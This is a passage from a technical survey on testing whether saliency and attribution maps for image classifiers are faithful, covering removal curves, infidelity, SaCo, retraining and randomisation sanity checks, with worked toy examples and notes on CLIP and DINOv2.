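One can also remove the least important patches first. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes this reverse order and proposes measuring a map's quality by the area between the two removal curves. If the map is right, the score should fall slowly when the least important patches go first and quickly when the most important do. If hidden patches are filled the same way in both tests, removing the least important first traces the insertion curve backwards. The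 gap is then the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42 for the Shapley map and 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08 for the dog map. A random ranking has an average gap of zero, since the reverse of a random order is also random. Zero is therefore a natural reference point for the gap, which a deletion or insertion area alone does not have.

Masking tests on real images require a choice of how to hide pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues considered constant grey, blur and cropping, and warned that any of them can introduce false evidence. For example, if the first pixels restored to a blank canvas form an oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. With these settings,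 RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 on ImageNet with the convolutional network ResNet-50, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE had some advantage in these masking tests because it also computes its maps from masked images.

The two tests also use different images, and so different neighbourhoods in the sense of the previous section. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion because it begins at the original photograph and its early steps stay close to it, while insertion begins at an arbitrary baseline far away. It also reports that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, so changing a map's resolution can improve one score and worsen the other. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine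 both scores. In its insertion results on 2,000 ImageNet images, a random map beat Occlusion in three of four comparisons, in one of them by 0.233 to 0.154. Occlusion can still be useful despite this result, because it measures how far the model's output falls from its value on the full image, while insertion measures how far the output rises from its value on an almost empty one.

Papers also differ in how much of the image the curve covers. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most go through all the pixels, but some stop at 50%, 30% or even 3.6%. For an image split into 196 patches, 3.6% is only seven patches. Areas under the deletion curve from two papers are comparable only if both use the same filling, stopping point and explained score.

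The toy model shows the effect of the explained score. When the explained score is the probability of dog against the rival class wolf, it depends only on the caption. The deletion area, now measured in plain probability, is 0.56 for the Shapley order and 0.90 for the dog map. Neither can get near zero, because the probability of dog is still 50% without the caption.

### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

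Deletion and insertion ignore the size of the attribution values. Two other scores use it. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the faithfulness of a map φ as a correlation:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S|=k}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; F(x)-F(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

One masking test hides random sets S of k patches, one set at a time, and correlates the fall in the model's score with the sum of the map's attributions for those patches. If the two rise and fall together across sets, the correlation is close to 1. Bhatt and colleagues fix k and sample the sets, and they admit that sampling may give an inaccurate estimate. On pretrained models, researchers have had trouble ranking methods by this correlation at all.

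The choice of k can change which map has the higher correlation. In the toy model with k = 1, the single-removal map has a correlation of 1 by definition, and the Shapley map has 0.91. With k = 2, the Shapley map has 0.94 and the single-removal map has 0.86. The order reverses because the toy model adds a bonus when the head and body are both visible. Hiding both patches lowers the output by 3 points, which is the sum of their Shapley values, while their single-removal values add up to 5.

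A correlation does not change if one doubles every value in the map or adds the same amount to each. Infidelity is stricter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the expected squared gap between the change that the map predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[F(x)-F(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

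Here I is a random change drawn from the distribution μ and subtracted from the image. In the toy model, I has a 1 for each hidden patch and a 0 for the others, so $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the hidden patches' attributions. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the masks hide one patch at a time. The Shapley map predicts a fall of 2 for the head and 1 for the body, but the real falls are 3 and 2. Its predictions for the caption and the grass are correct, so its infidelity is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The map of single removals predicts all four falls correctly, so its infidelity is 0. Suppose instead that the only mask hides the whole image, which lowers the score by 6. The Shapley values add up to 6, so their infidelity is 0, while the single removals add up to 8, so their infidelity is (8 − 6)² = 4.

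| | Single removals | Shapley | Dog map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, one patch hidden | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Correlation, two patches hidden | 0.86 | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| Infidelity, one patch hidden | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Infidelity, two patches hidden | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| Infidelity, whole image hidden | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The dog map also gets a perfect 0 in the last row, because with only this mask infidelity amounts to a test of completeness.

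Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the test only replaces the whole image with one baseline, the maps with the least infidelity are exactly the complete ones. Removing one feature at a time makes Occlusion optimal, and changing one feature by a vanishingly small amount makes the plain gradient optimal. Shapley values are optimal for a particular distribution over sets of features that favours very small and very large sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the best map for any fixed distribution as a generalised least-squares solution. The choice of masks therefore largely determines which attribution method scores best.

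For photographs, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove square blocks. They argue that removing random single pixels destroys little information, since the neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. This seems right, so a fair test of a map on images needs masks about the size of the things the model might recognise.

If these scores disagree, an evaluator has to choose which one to rely on. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare infidelity with two scores for short lists of important features. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when it receives only the listed features, and comprehensiveness is the fall when it receives everything else. They prove that any two of the three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This also happens in the toy model, where the dog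 map has a better infidelity than the map of single removals when the whole image is hidden, but a worse deletion area.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements to differences over what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim and how to combine the results. In their view, the word "faithfulness" does not settle these choices, which must depend on the explanation's purpose. This fits the toy model, where the direct way to learn whether the model would still give the dog label without the caption is to hide the caption. An average over thousands of random masks may rank methods sensibly, but it addresses that question only indirectly. The names of the measures also vary. In the vision transformer study described next, "comprehensiveness" means removing the least important pixels, and lower scores are better.

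### SaCo, and maps made of noise

A random map should at least get a worse faithfulness score than a good one. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, checked this for four common scores with ten attribution methods, three vision transformers and three image datasets. All four scores are computed by hiding pixels cumulatively, in steps of 10%. Random maps often did about as well as real methods and sometimes beat recent ones designed for transformers. Integrated Gradients was the best method on the three scores where the most important pixels are hidden first, and the worst on the score where the least important are hidden first.

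One of their examples suggests how this happens. For a photograph of a linnet, the model's confidence had collapsed by the time 30% of the pixels were removed, whether the order came from the random map or either of the other two, so the curves could hardly differ after that point. A likely reason is that a random map scatters its holes. Removing 10% of the pixels at random damages every patch in the image, taking about 26 of the 256 pixels in each, while a smooth map clears about a tenth of the patches and leaves the rest intact. The random map may therefore score well because scattered holes do more damage to a vision transformer, whatever they cover.

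Wu and colleagues propose a different score, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). It sorts the pixels by attribution into K groups of equal size and hides one group at a time, always starting from the complete image. Let $s_i$ be the total attribution in group i, with group 1 the highest, and $d_i$ the fall in the predicted class's probability when only that group is hidden. Then

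$$\mathrm{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pair of groups raises the map's score if the group with the higher attribution also has the larger effect, and lowers it otherwise. Pairs with a larger difference in attribution count for more. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a random map should average 0.

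Random maps scored near zero on all three datasets, and most real methods scored above zero. On ImageNet with ten groups, averaged over the three models, Transformer-MM, which combines attention with gradients, scored highest at 0.46. Two versions of relevance propagation scored 0.01 and 0.02, barely distinguishable from random maps. Adding gradients helped attention-only maps a lot, raising the score for the last layer's attention from 0.18 to 0.38. Image by image, SaCo's correlation with the four older scores was only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another.

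SaCo's low correlation with other scores shows that it measures something different, but not that it measures faithfulness better. Random maps score zero by construction, both on SaCo and on the area between two removal curves. A stronger check would use models for which the correct explanation is known.

In the toy model, with one patch per group, the Shapley map and the map of single removals both score a perfect 1. The dog map scores 0.4, surprisingly high for a map that misses half the evidence. The head and the caption each cause a fall of 3, and the formula counts this tie in the map's favour. If the caption caused a fall of 3.01, the dog map's score would drop to −0.2. SaCo uses the size of the differences in attribution but only the order of the effects, so a tiny difference in effect can decide a heavily weighted pair.

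Because SaCo hides one group at a time, it also misses duplicated evidence. If a picture contains the same caption twice and either copy is enough for the model, removing one doesn't change the output. A map that marks both copies would therefore score lower if they fell into different groups. Cumulative removal would detect their effect once both copies were gone.

The number of groups matters as well:

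| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

ATTCAT ranks sixth of the ten methods with five groups and second with twenty. Wu and colleagues reasonably regard K as a trade-off between computing time and detail, but readers can't see such changes in rank when a paper reports only one K.

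### How researchers use these tests now

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, are a typical recent case. They propose BiCAM, a class activation map for vision transformers that keeps negative values, so that it shows evidence against a class as well as for it. To test it, they set the 196 patches of each image to zero one by one, once from the most important and once from the least, and report the difference between the two areas as "faithfulness". The model is ViT-B/16, a Base-size transformer with 16-pixel patches, and these are the ImageNet results:

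| | Attention rollout | LRP-based | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first (higher is better) | 0.474 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.548 |
| Most important first (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| Difference | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |

BiCAM has the largest difference on ImageNet and on two datasets with several objects per image, and Su and Luo report that a statistical test confirmed its lead on all three. On ImageNet, its whole advantage over AG-CAM, a gradient-weighted attention map, comes from the test that removes the least important patches first. AG-CAM is slightly better at finding the patches whose removal hurts most. All four methods score well above zero, the average for a random order.

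As is usual in this literature, Su and Luo chose the rivals, settings and test for their own method, BiCAM. However, they tuned it for localisation rather than faithfulness. On the VOC dataset, they tried several versions and kept the one that overlapped best with the marked objects. Its faithfulness was 0.463, while a version with stronger smoothing of the attention weights reached 0.490. If other teams make different choices for their methods, a gap of 0.013 on ImageNet is weak evidence for ranking them.

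Some papers report results for only one removal order. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on vision transformers by removing pixels from least to most important, and treats the method with the flattest curve as the most faithful. This shows that the lowest-ranked pixels are dispensable, but it is weaker evidence about the order of the highest-ranked pixels, which are the ones people look at. One order is not enough to rank methods, since Integrated Gradients moved from best to worst when Wu and colleagues reversed the order.

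Other methods come close to optimising the test itself. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a greedy search that divides the image into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. The insertion curve plots these same scores on partly visible images. On one set of images, a better starting set of regions raises the greedy search's insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868 for CLIP ViT-L/14. For CLIP RN101, a convolutional version, the same change improves insertion from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsens deletion from 0.046 to 0.072.

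A high insertion area is weak evidence that such a method is faithful in any wider sense, because the search is designed to raise it. The result is still useful if read literally, as a small set of regions that is enough for CLIP's answer when the rest of the image is hidden in this particular way. The plain search also takes a lot of computation, about 4,000 runs of the model per image.

### Masked images are unlike training images

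All these tests share a weakness because they use photographs with holes, while networks learn from whole photographs. The score may fall because the model lost evidence it was using, or simply because the image is unlike any it has seen. Only a fall caused by lost evidence tells us about the original prediction.

How much this matters depends on the kind of disturbance. Suppose that in the toy model any single grey square lowers the score by 1 extra point, wherever it is. The drops in score for head, body, grass and caption become 4, 3, 1 and 4. Correlation over single patches and SaCo do not change, because every patch gets the same extra point. The single-removal map's infidelity rises from 0 to 1, although the map still gives the correct contribution of each patch. Comparing maps at equal numbers of hidden patches therefore cancels a uniform effect, but not one that depends on the shape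 of the holes. Real maps do differ in whether the holes are scattered pixels or solid blocks.

#### Retraining on the masked images

The best-known response is to train a network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method as RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. ROAR removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls even though the network was trained on masked images, the missing pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

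If accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information. The paper warns that if features are fully redundant, accuracy might hold until all of them are gone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. This shows that even small images contain a lot of redundancy, but it also counts against those three methods' maps, since other methods found pixels whose removal lowered accuracy earlier.

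*GANMEX* (2020) points out a more basic problem, which is that ROAR measures a series of new networks rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose every dog picture in a dataset has a caption, and a classifier reads only the captions. A faithful map marks the caption. ROAR removes the captions, and the new network learns to recognise dogs by their heads and bodies with hardly any loss of accuracy, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR gives evidence about which pixels carry information about the labels in a dataset. It doesn't test whether a map is faithful to one fixed copy of CLIP, however careful the retraining is.

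Smooth maps also have an unfair advantage. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than a finer-grained method, which caught up once its maps were blurred. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, but it turns scattered holes in the masked image into solid ones, which a retrained network can't easily fill in from the surroundings. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this a blurriness bias and finds it in both ROAR and its successor, ROAD.

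In any case, ROAR requires training too many networks to be practical for foundation models. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repetitions, which required training 120 networks. The original benchmark's five repetitions would have required 200. The paper used CIFAR-10 because that many training runs on ImageNet were infeasible, and CLIP's training set is far larger than ImageNet.

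#### Noisy filling and the shape of the mask

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes another flaw in ROAR: the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. A map that marks the whole dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the network can recognize the dog from that shape. The explainer from the previous section that marks one fixed patch per class would reveal the label completely. Such clues keep accuracy high after removal, so ROAR may give a map a low score because it outlines the object well.

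*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) addresses this leak with ROAD (Remove And Debias), which makes holes hard to detect and skips the retraining. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Some neighbours are missing too, so it finds the values by solving a set of linear equations. In a row of four pixels with values 10, ?, ?, 40, where each unknown is the mean of the two pixels beside it, the solution is 20 and 30. ROAD then adds a little random noise, because a network could easily spot pixels that exactly equal the average of their neighbours.

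The filled image has no sharp edges or grey squares, a clear improvement on a constant colour, and the only extra computation is solving the equations for each image. But the method fills a large hole with a smooth colour gradient, which still doesn't look like a photograph. The filling also carries over some information from the edge of the hole, so the removal is incomplete. Without retraining, the test again relies on the original network treating the filled regions as if they were empty.

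#### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out and not replaced, because it accepts shorter input sequences. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain et al., 2022) showed that blacking out patches can bias a model's predictions, and argued that dropping the corresponding tokens from a transformer's input is a more natural way to represent missing regions. With 50 of 196 patches hidden, the model receives the class token and the other 146 patches, which keep their original position vectors.

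The method has to drop tokens before the first layer, because self-attention spreads their content to the other tokens from that layer on. It also works only with whole patches, so a pixel-level map must first be summed or averaged within each patch. It does not work for convolutional networks such as CLIP RN101.

Dropping tokens doesn't fully remove the objection. A model that has always received the full grid may behave unusually on a shorter sequence, and the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the shape of the removed region. However, without retraining, the model can't have learned to associate particular shapes with particular labels.

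#### Fine-tuning on random masks

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and co-authors proposed in 2024, is a compromise between retraining the model and leaving it unchanged. It fine-tunes the model once on randomly masked images. Because the masks are random rather than based on an attribution map, their shape can't reveal the label, and one fine-tuned copy works for every method being compared. During the test, F-Fidelity hides only a random subset of the patches that a map selects, which keeps the amount of masking within the range used in fine-tuning.

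This deals with the leak and most of the strangeness of masked images, and it takes one training run instead of 120. The objection from *GANMEX* still applies in a milder form, because the fine-tuned copy is not quite the model that the maps explain. If the original relied on a small caption and random masks often hid it, the copy may have learned to rely on the dog instead. Comparing the two models' scores on whole images and on images with only the caption hidden could reveal such a shift, although agreement there would not prove that they use the same evidence elsewhere.

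#### What one can afford with a fixed model

| Approach | Extra training | Use with a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new network for each method, removal level and repetition | Not affordable, and it tests other networks |
| ROAD | None | Yes, even if one can only submit images |
| Dropping tokens | None | Yes, for vision transformers with accessible code |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuning run | Only on a copy, and only with access to the weights |

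For a frozen CLIP or DINOv2, this leaves ROAD and dropped tokens. Using both is sensible because they fail in different ways. If one map beats another under both methods, whether the most or least important regions are removed first, the result probably does not depend on how the filled regions look. If the maps' ranking flips, the test has mostly measured the effects of the masking method.

Running the model takes little compute compared with training it, but masking tests differ a good deal in how many runs they need. SaCo with ten groups takes 11 runs per image, one for the complete image and one for each group. Removing 196 patches one by one in both directions takes nearly 400 runs per image, or almost 400,000 for each method on 1,000 images.

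DINOv2 users train the probe themselves, so they can also include images with randomly dropped patches in its training data. This takes little extra work and leaves the underlying network unchanged. They can then explain and test the same classifier. However, only the final layer adapts, so the frozen network may still produce unusual features for incomplete images. Users also have to train the probe this way before computing the attribution maps, because changing the probe changes the score being explained.

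## Tests that randomise the model or its labels

Unlike masking tests, which change the image, randomisation tests keep the image and destroy what the model has learned. If replacing the network's weights with random numbers leaves the map of a dog photograph looking the same, the map cannot have shown anything the network learned in training.

### The two tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. The weight test randomises a trained network's layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, and recomputes the map after each step until every layer is random. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were. The label test trains a second network of the same architecture on shuffled labels until its output matches those labels for more than 95% of the training images. This network has only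 memorised its training set and can do no better than guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of the properly trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks for digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the pixel values with their signs
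- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- SSIM, an index that compares the means, variances and covariance of small windows
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions

Two maps of pure noise scored below 0.1 on all four.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline stays |
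| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods failed the test that randomises the model's weights. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from a copy with random weights were practically indistinguishable.

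### Why a map can survive

Some explanation methods behave much like an edge detector, which can draw a convincing outline of a dog without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with a single convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform region all units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant there and can change only near an edge.

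Suppose a row of pixels contains the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, with more 1s to the left and more 5s to the right. The filter (−1, −1, 1) is active only at the last dark pixel, and the gradient map is 0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The opposite filter (1, 1, −1) gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1. The two networks have opposite weights, but their maps differ only by a constant and both mark the edge. This example explains how edges can appear without learning, but it does not explain how every method behaves, since the plain gradient did change under randomisation in deep networks.

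Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can preserve an outline in another way. For example, four pixels might have brightness 0, 0, 10 and 8, with gradients of 3, −2, 1 and −1 in the trained network and −1, 4, 2 and 2 in the random one. The two sets of gradients have a correlation of −0.93. Multiplied by the input, they become 0, 0, 10, −8 and 0, 0, 20, 16. The absolute values of the two maps have a correlation of 1, while the signed values have a correlation of 0.23. Black pixels get zero whatever their gradients, which is why the effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is black.

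A map can also look like an edge drawing and still depend on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents masks that aim to show which pixels are sufficient to produce a model's output. The masks resemble the output of edge detectors, but on 100 ImageNet images, those from the trained network and those from a fully randomised one had a correlation of only 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%.

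### Similarity measures and preprocessing

Whether a method passes can depend on how one compares its maps. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM passed, but by SSIM its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two guided methods that failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more general problem, which is that noise helps a method pass. The second factor of SSIM is

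$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps A and B in a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so they get an almost perfect result. Correlation has the same weakness. Suppose randomisation leaves the informative part of a map completely unchanged, but each map also contains independent noise. If the noise has the same variance as the informative part, the correlation is 0.5, and if it has nine times the variance, the correlation is 0.1. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so they may have passed partly for this reason.

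Preprocessing also affects the results. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, which lets a single extreme pixel shrink all the others. This affects SSIM but not rank correlation. Taking absolute values removes the sign, and Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, that their method passes the test if one keeps the signs. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same drop in signed rank correlation.

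That reply is weaker than it looks, because the signed correlation averages zero over many random output layers even if all the maps have the same outline. Integrated Gradients is linear in the score, so reversing the sign of every output weight reverses the sign of the map. The usual random initialisation makes any set of weights as likely as the same set with its signs reversed, so the positive and negative correlations cancel. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) avoids this cancellation by computing the correlation from signed maps and then taking its absolute value. In practice, the comparison should use the maps as people see them. If the software displays absolute values, a change in sign doesn't show that the displayed map has changed.

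### What a partly random network still passes on

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after the upper layers are randomised. A network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the randomised upper layers. If φ does not respond to a patch of sky, no g can respond to it, so a faithful map must give the sky zero both before and after randomisation. When they randomised VGG-16, another convolutional network, from layer 12 upwards, relevance propagation still marked faces and the outline of a fish, but not grass or the surface of a lake.

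Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose two groups contain equally many units, and every activation in the stronger group is at least ten times as large as any in the weaker group. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the weaker group's contribution equals or exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group in at most about 3% of draws. The theorem assumes non-negative activations, so it does not apply directly to vision transformers.

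Their argument about skip connections (also called residual connections) is more relevant to transformers. In ResNet-34, a convolutional network that has them, randomising one late layer left the class logits strongly correlated with their original values. The map also hardly changed, which was correct because the output had not changed much.

A change in the map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's output changed. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) explains the distance between two embeddings, a score similar to CLIP's. Randomising one layer on its own left a rank correlation of 0.92 between the original and new maps, while randomising any one of three other layers lowered it to about 0.1. Either the method misses what the layer with the 0.92 correlation does, or that layer has little effect on the distance. Comparing the distances before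 and after randomisation would help to tell which.

Randomising the whole network removes the trained lower layers from the comparison, but it can make the model useless for the test. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on the image regions that LIME hides, so LIME's map was flat. The paper assigns flat maps a similarity of zero by convention.

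Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. In their tests on three convolutional networks, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods under randomisation but better when the highest-ranked regions of the image were blurred. They acknowledge that blurring is also an imperfect test, but it is at least run on the trained model that people use. They recommend treating randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights have any effect on the map.

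### The influence of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, and a trained network should also use it. The two networks' saliency maps then agree even though the method is working properly. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the test uses.

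To separate the two, they built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair using only the picture from a fixed group of five classes. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on such pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation marked both pictures for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so on this task the test gave no reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation.

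These examples, which Yona and Greenfeld compared by eye, refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. The concern remains for ordinary photographs with one large object in the middle. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map for such a photograph, the map gives no evidence of what training added, whether the method or the picture is at fault. A good test needs images in which the object and the evidence are in different places. The proof about backward rules is a separate reason to distrust some methods of this kind.

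### The revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each map over N slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, so that no trained layers remain beneath the random ones. The results settled at about N = 50. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed less after randomisation than they had in the original test. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

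Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into B bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram and reports the relative rise after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network and $p_b$ is the share of values in bin b. The idea is that a random network's output contains less information, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly. For example, a map of 16 patches with 12 low values and 4 high ones has an entropy of 0.56. If randomisation spreads the values evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is 1.47.

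This test needs only two maps per image, and it no longer gives a good score to pure noise, because the entropy of noise is high from the start. But a histogram doesn't record position, so if the four high values all moved from the dog to the sky, q would be exactly 0.

The new test changed the rankings considerably. Guided Backpropagation ranked above Gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. A random map ranked lower than it had under the original test, though in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation ranked below it. No method ranked first on every task. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten pass if the only requirement is that explanations depend on the model's weights.

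Hedström and colleagues also checked the tests themselves. A reliable test should give similar results after minor disturbances to the images or the model and different results after severe ones. They combined these requirements into a score with a maximum of 1. These are its averages over their four groups of explanation methods:

| Dataset and network | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
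| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The efficient version is clearly better on digits, but all three are about equally reliable on ImageNet. All four networks tested are convolutional, so the results are weak evidence for choosing a test for CLIP or DINOv2.

### Vision transformers and frozen backbones

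In recent tests on vision transformers, the result again depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a transformer for medical images that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the top 10% of patches in the new and original maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, two unrelated maps with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer designed to be interpretable and likewise found more similarity with the Pearson correlation than with the rank correlation.

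*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-small, a standard vision transformer, from the top down and judged by eye that its maps were destroyed. A map built from attention should pass this test easily. CLIP has been tested less in this way. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, cite the 2018 tests and include CLIP as one of their three models, but none of their six measures randomises anything.

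Many users of these models explain a small classifier on a frozen backbone. Wróbel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the class token of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and *Finer-CAM* (2025) used linear classifiers on CLIP and DINOv2 features. These models have the split g(φ(x)), where φ is the backbone and g is the classifier, so one can randomise either part.

Randomising only the classifier tests whether the map depends on how the features are combined into a class score. For a linear attribution method, the value of patch i for class k is

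$$\Phi_i(F_k) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\Phi_i(h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the j-th feature of the backbone and $w_{kj}$ its weight. New weights mix the same feature maps in different proportions. If all the features respond to the dog and none to the sky, every mixture will show that, and a similar outline is no fault. Randomising the backbone replaces the feature maps themselves, so it tests whether the explanation depends on pretraining.

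Attention rollout shows why both tests are necessary. It does not use the score being explained, so randomising the classifier leaves its map unchanged. Randomising the backbone changes the attention weights and therefore the map, so someone who ran only that test would conclude that rollout passes. For CLIP with prompts, replacing the text vectors with random ones is equivalent to randomising the classifier.

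The label test is harder to apply to foundation models. DINOv2's pretraining used no labels, and a label test for CLIP would mean repeating its whole pretraining with shuffled captions. One can instead shuffle the labels used to train a linear probe, but the 2018 test requires the model to memorise the shuffled labels. A linear probe on 768 features is only guaranteed to fit arbitrary labels for up to 769 images, and ImageNet has over a million, so the probe would memorise them only on a very small dataset.

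### Dependence on the weights is not accuracy

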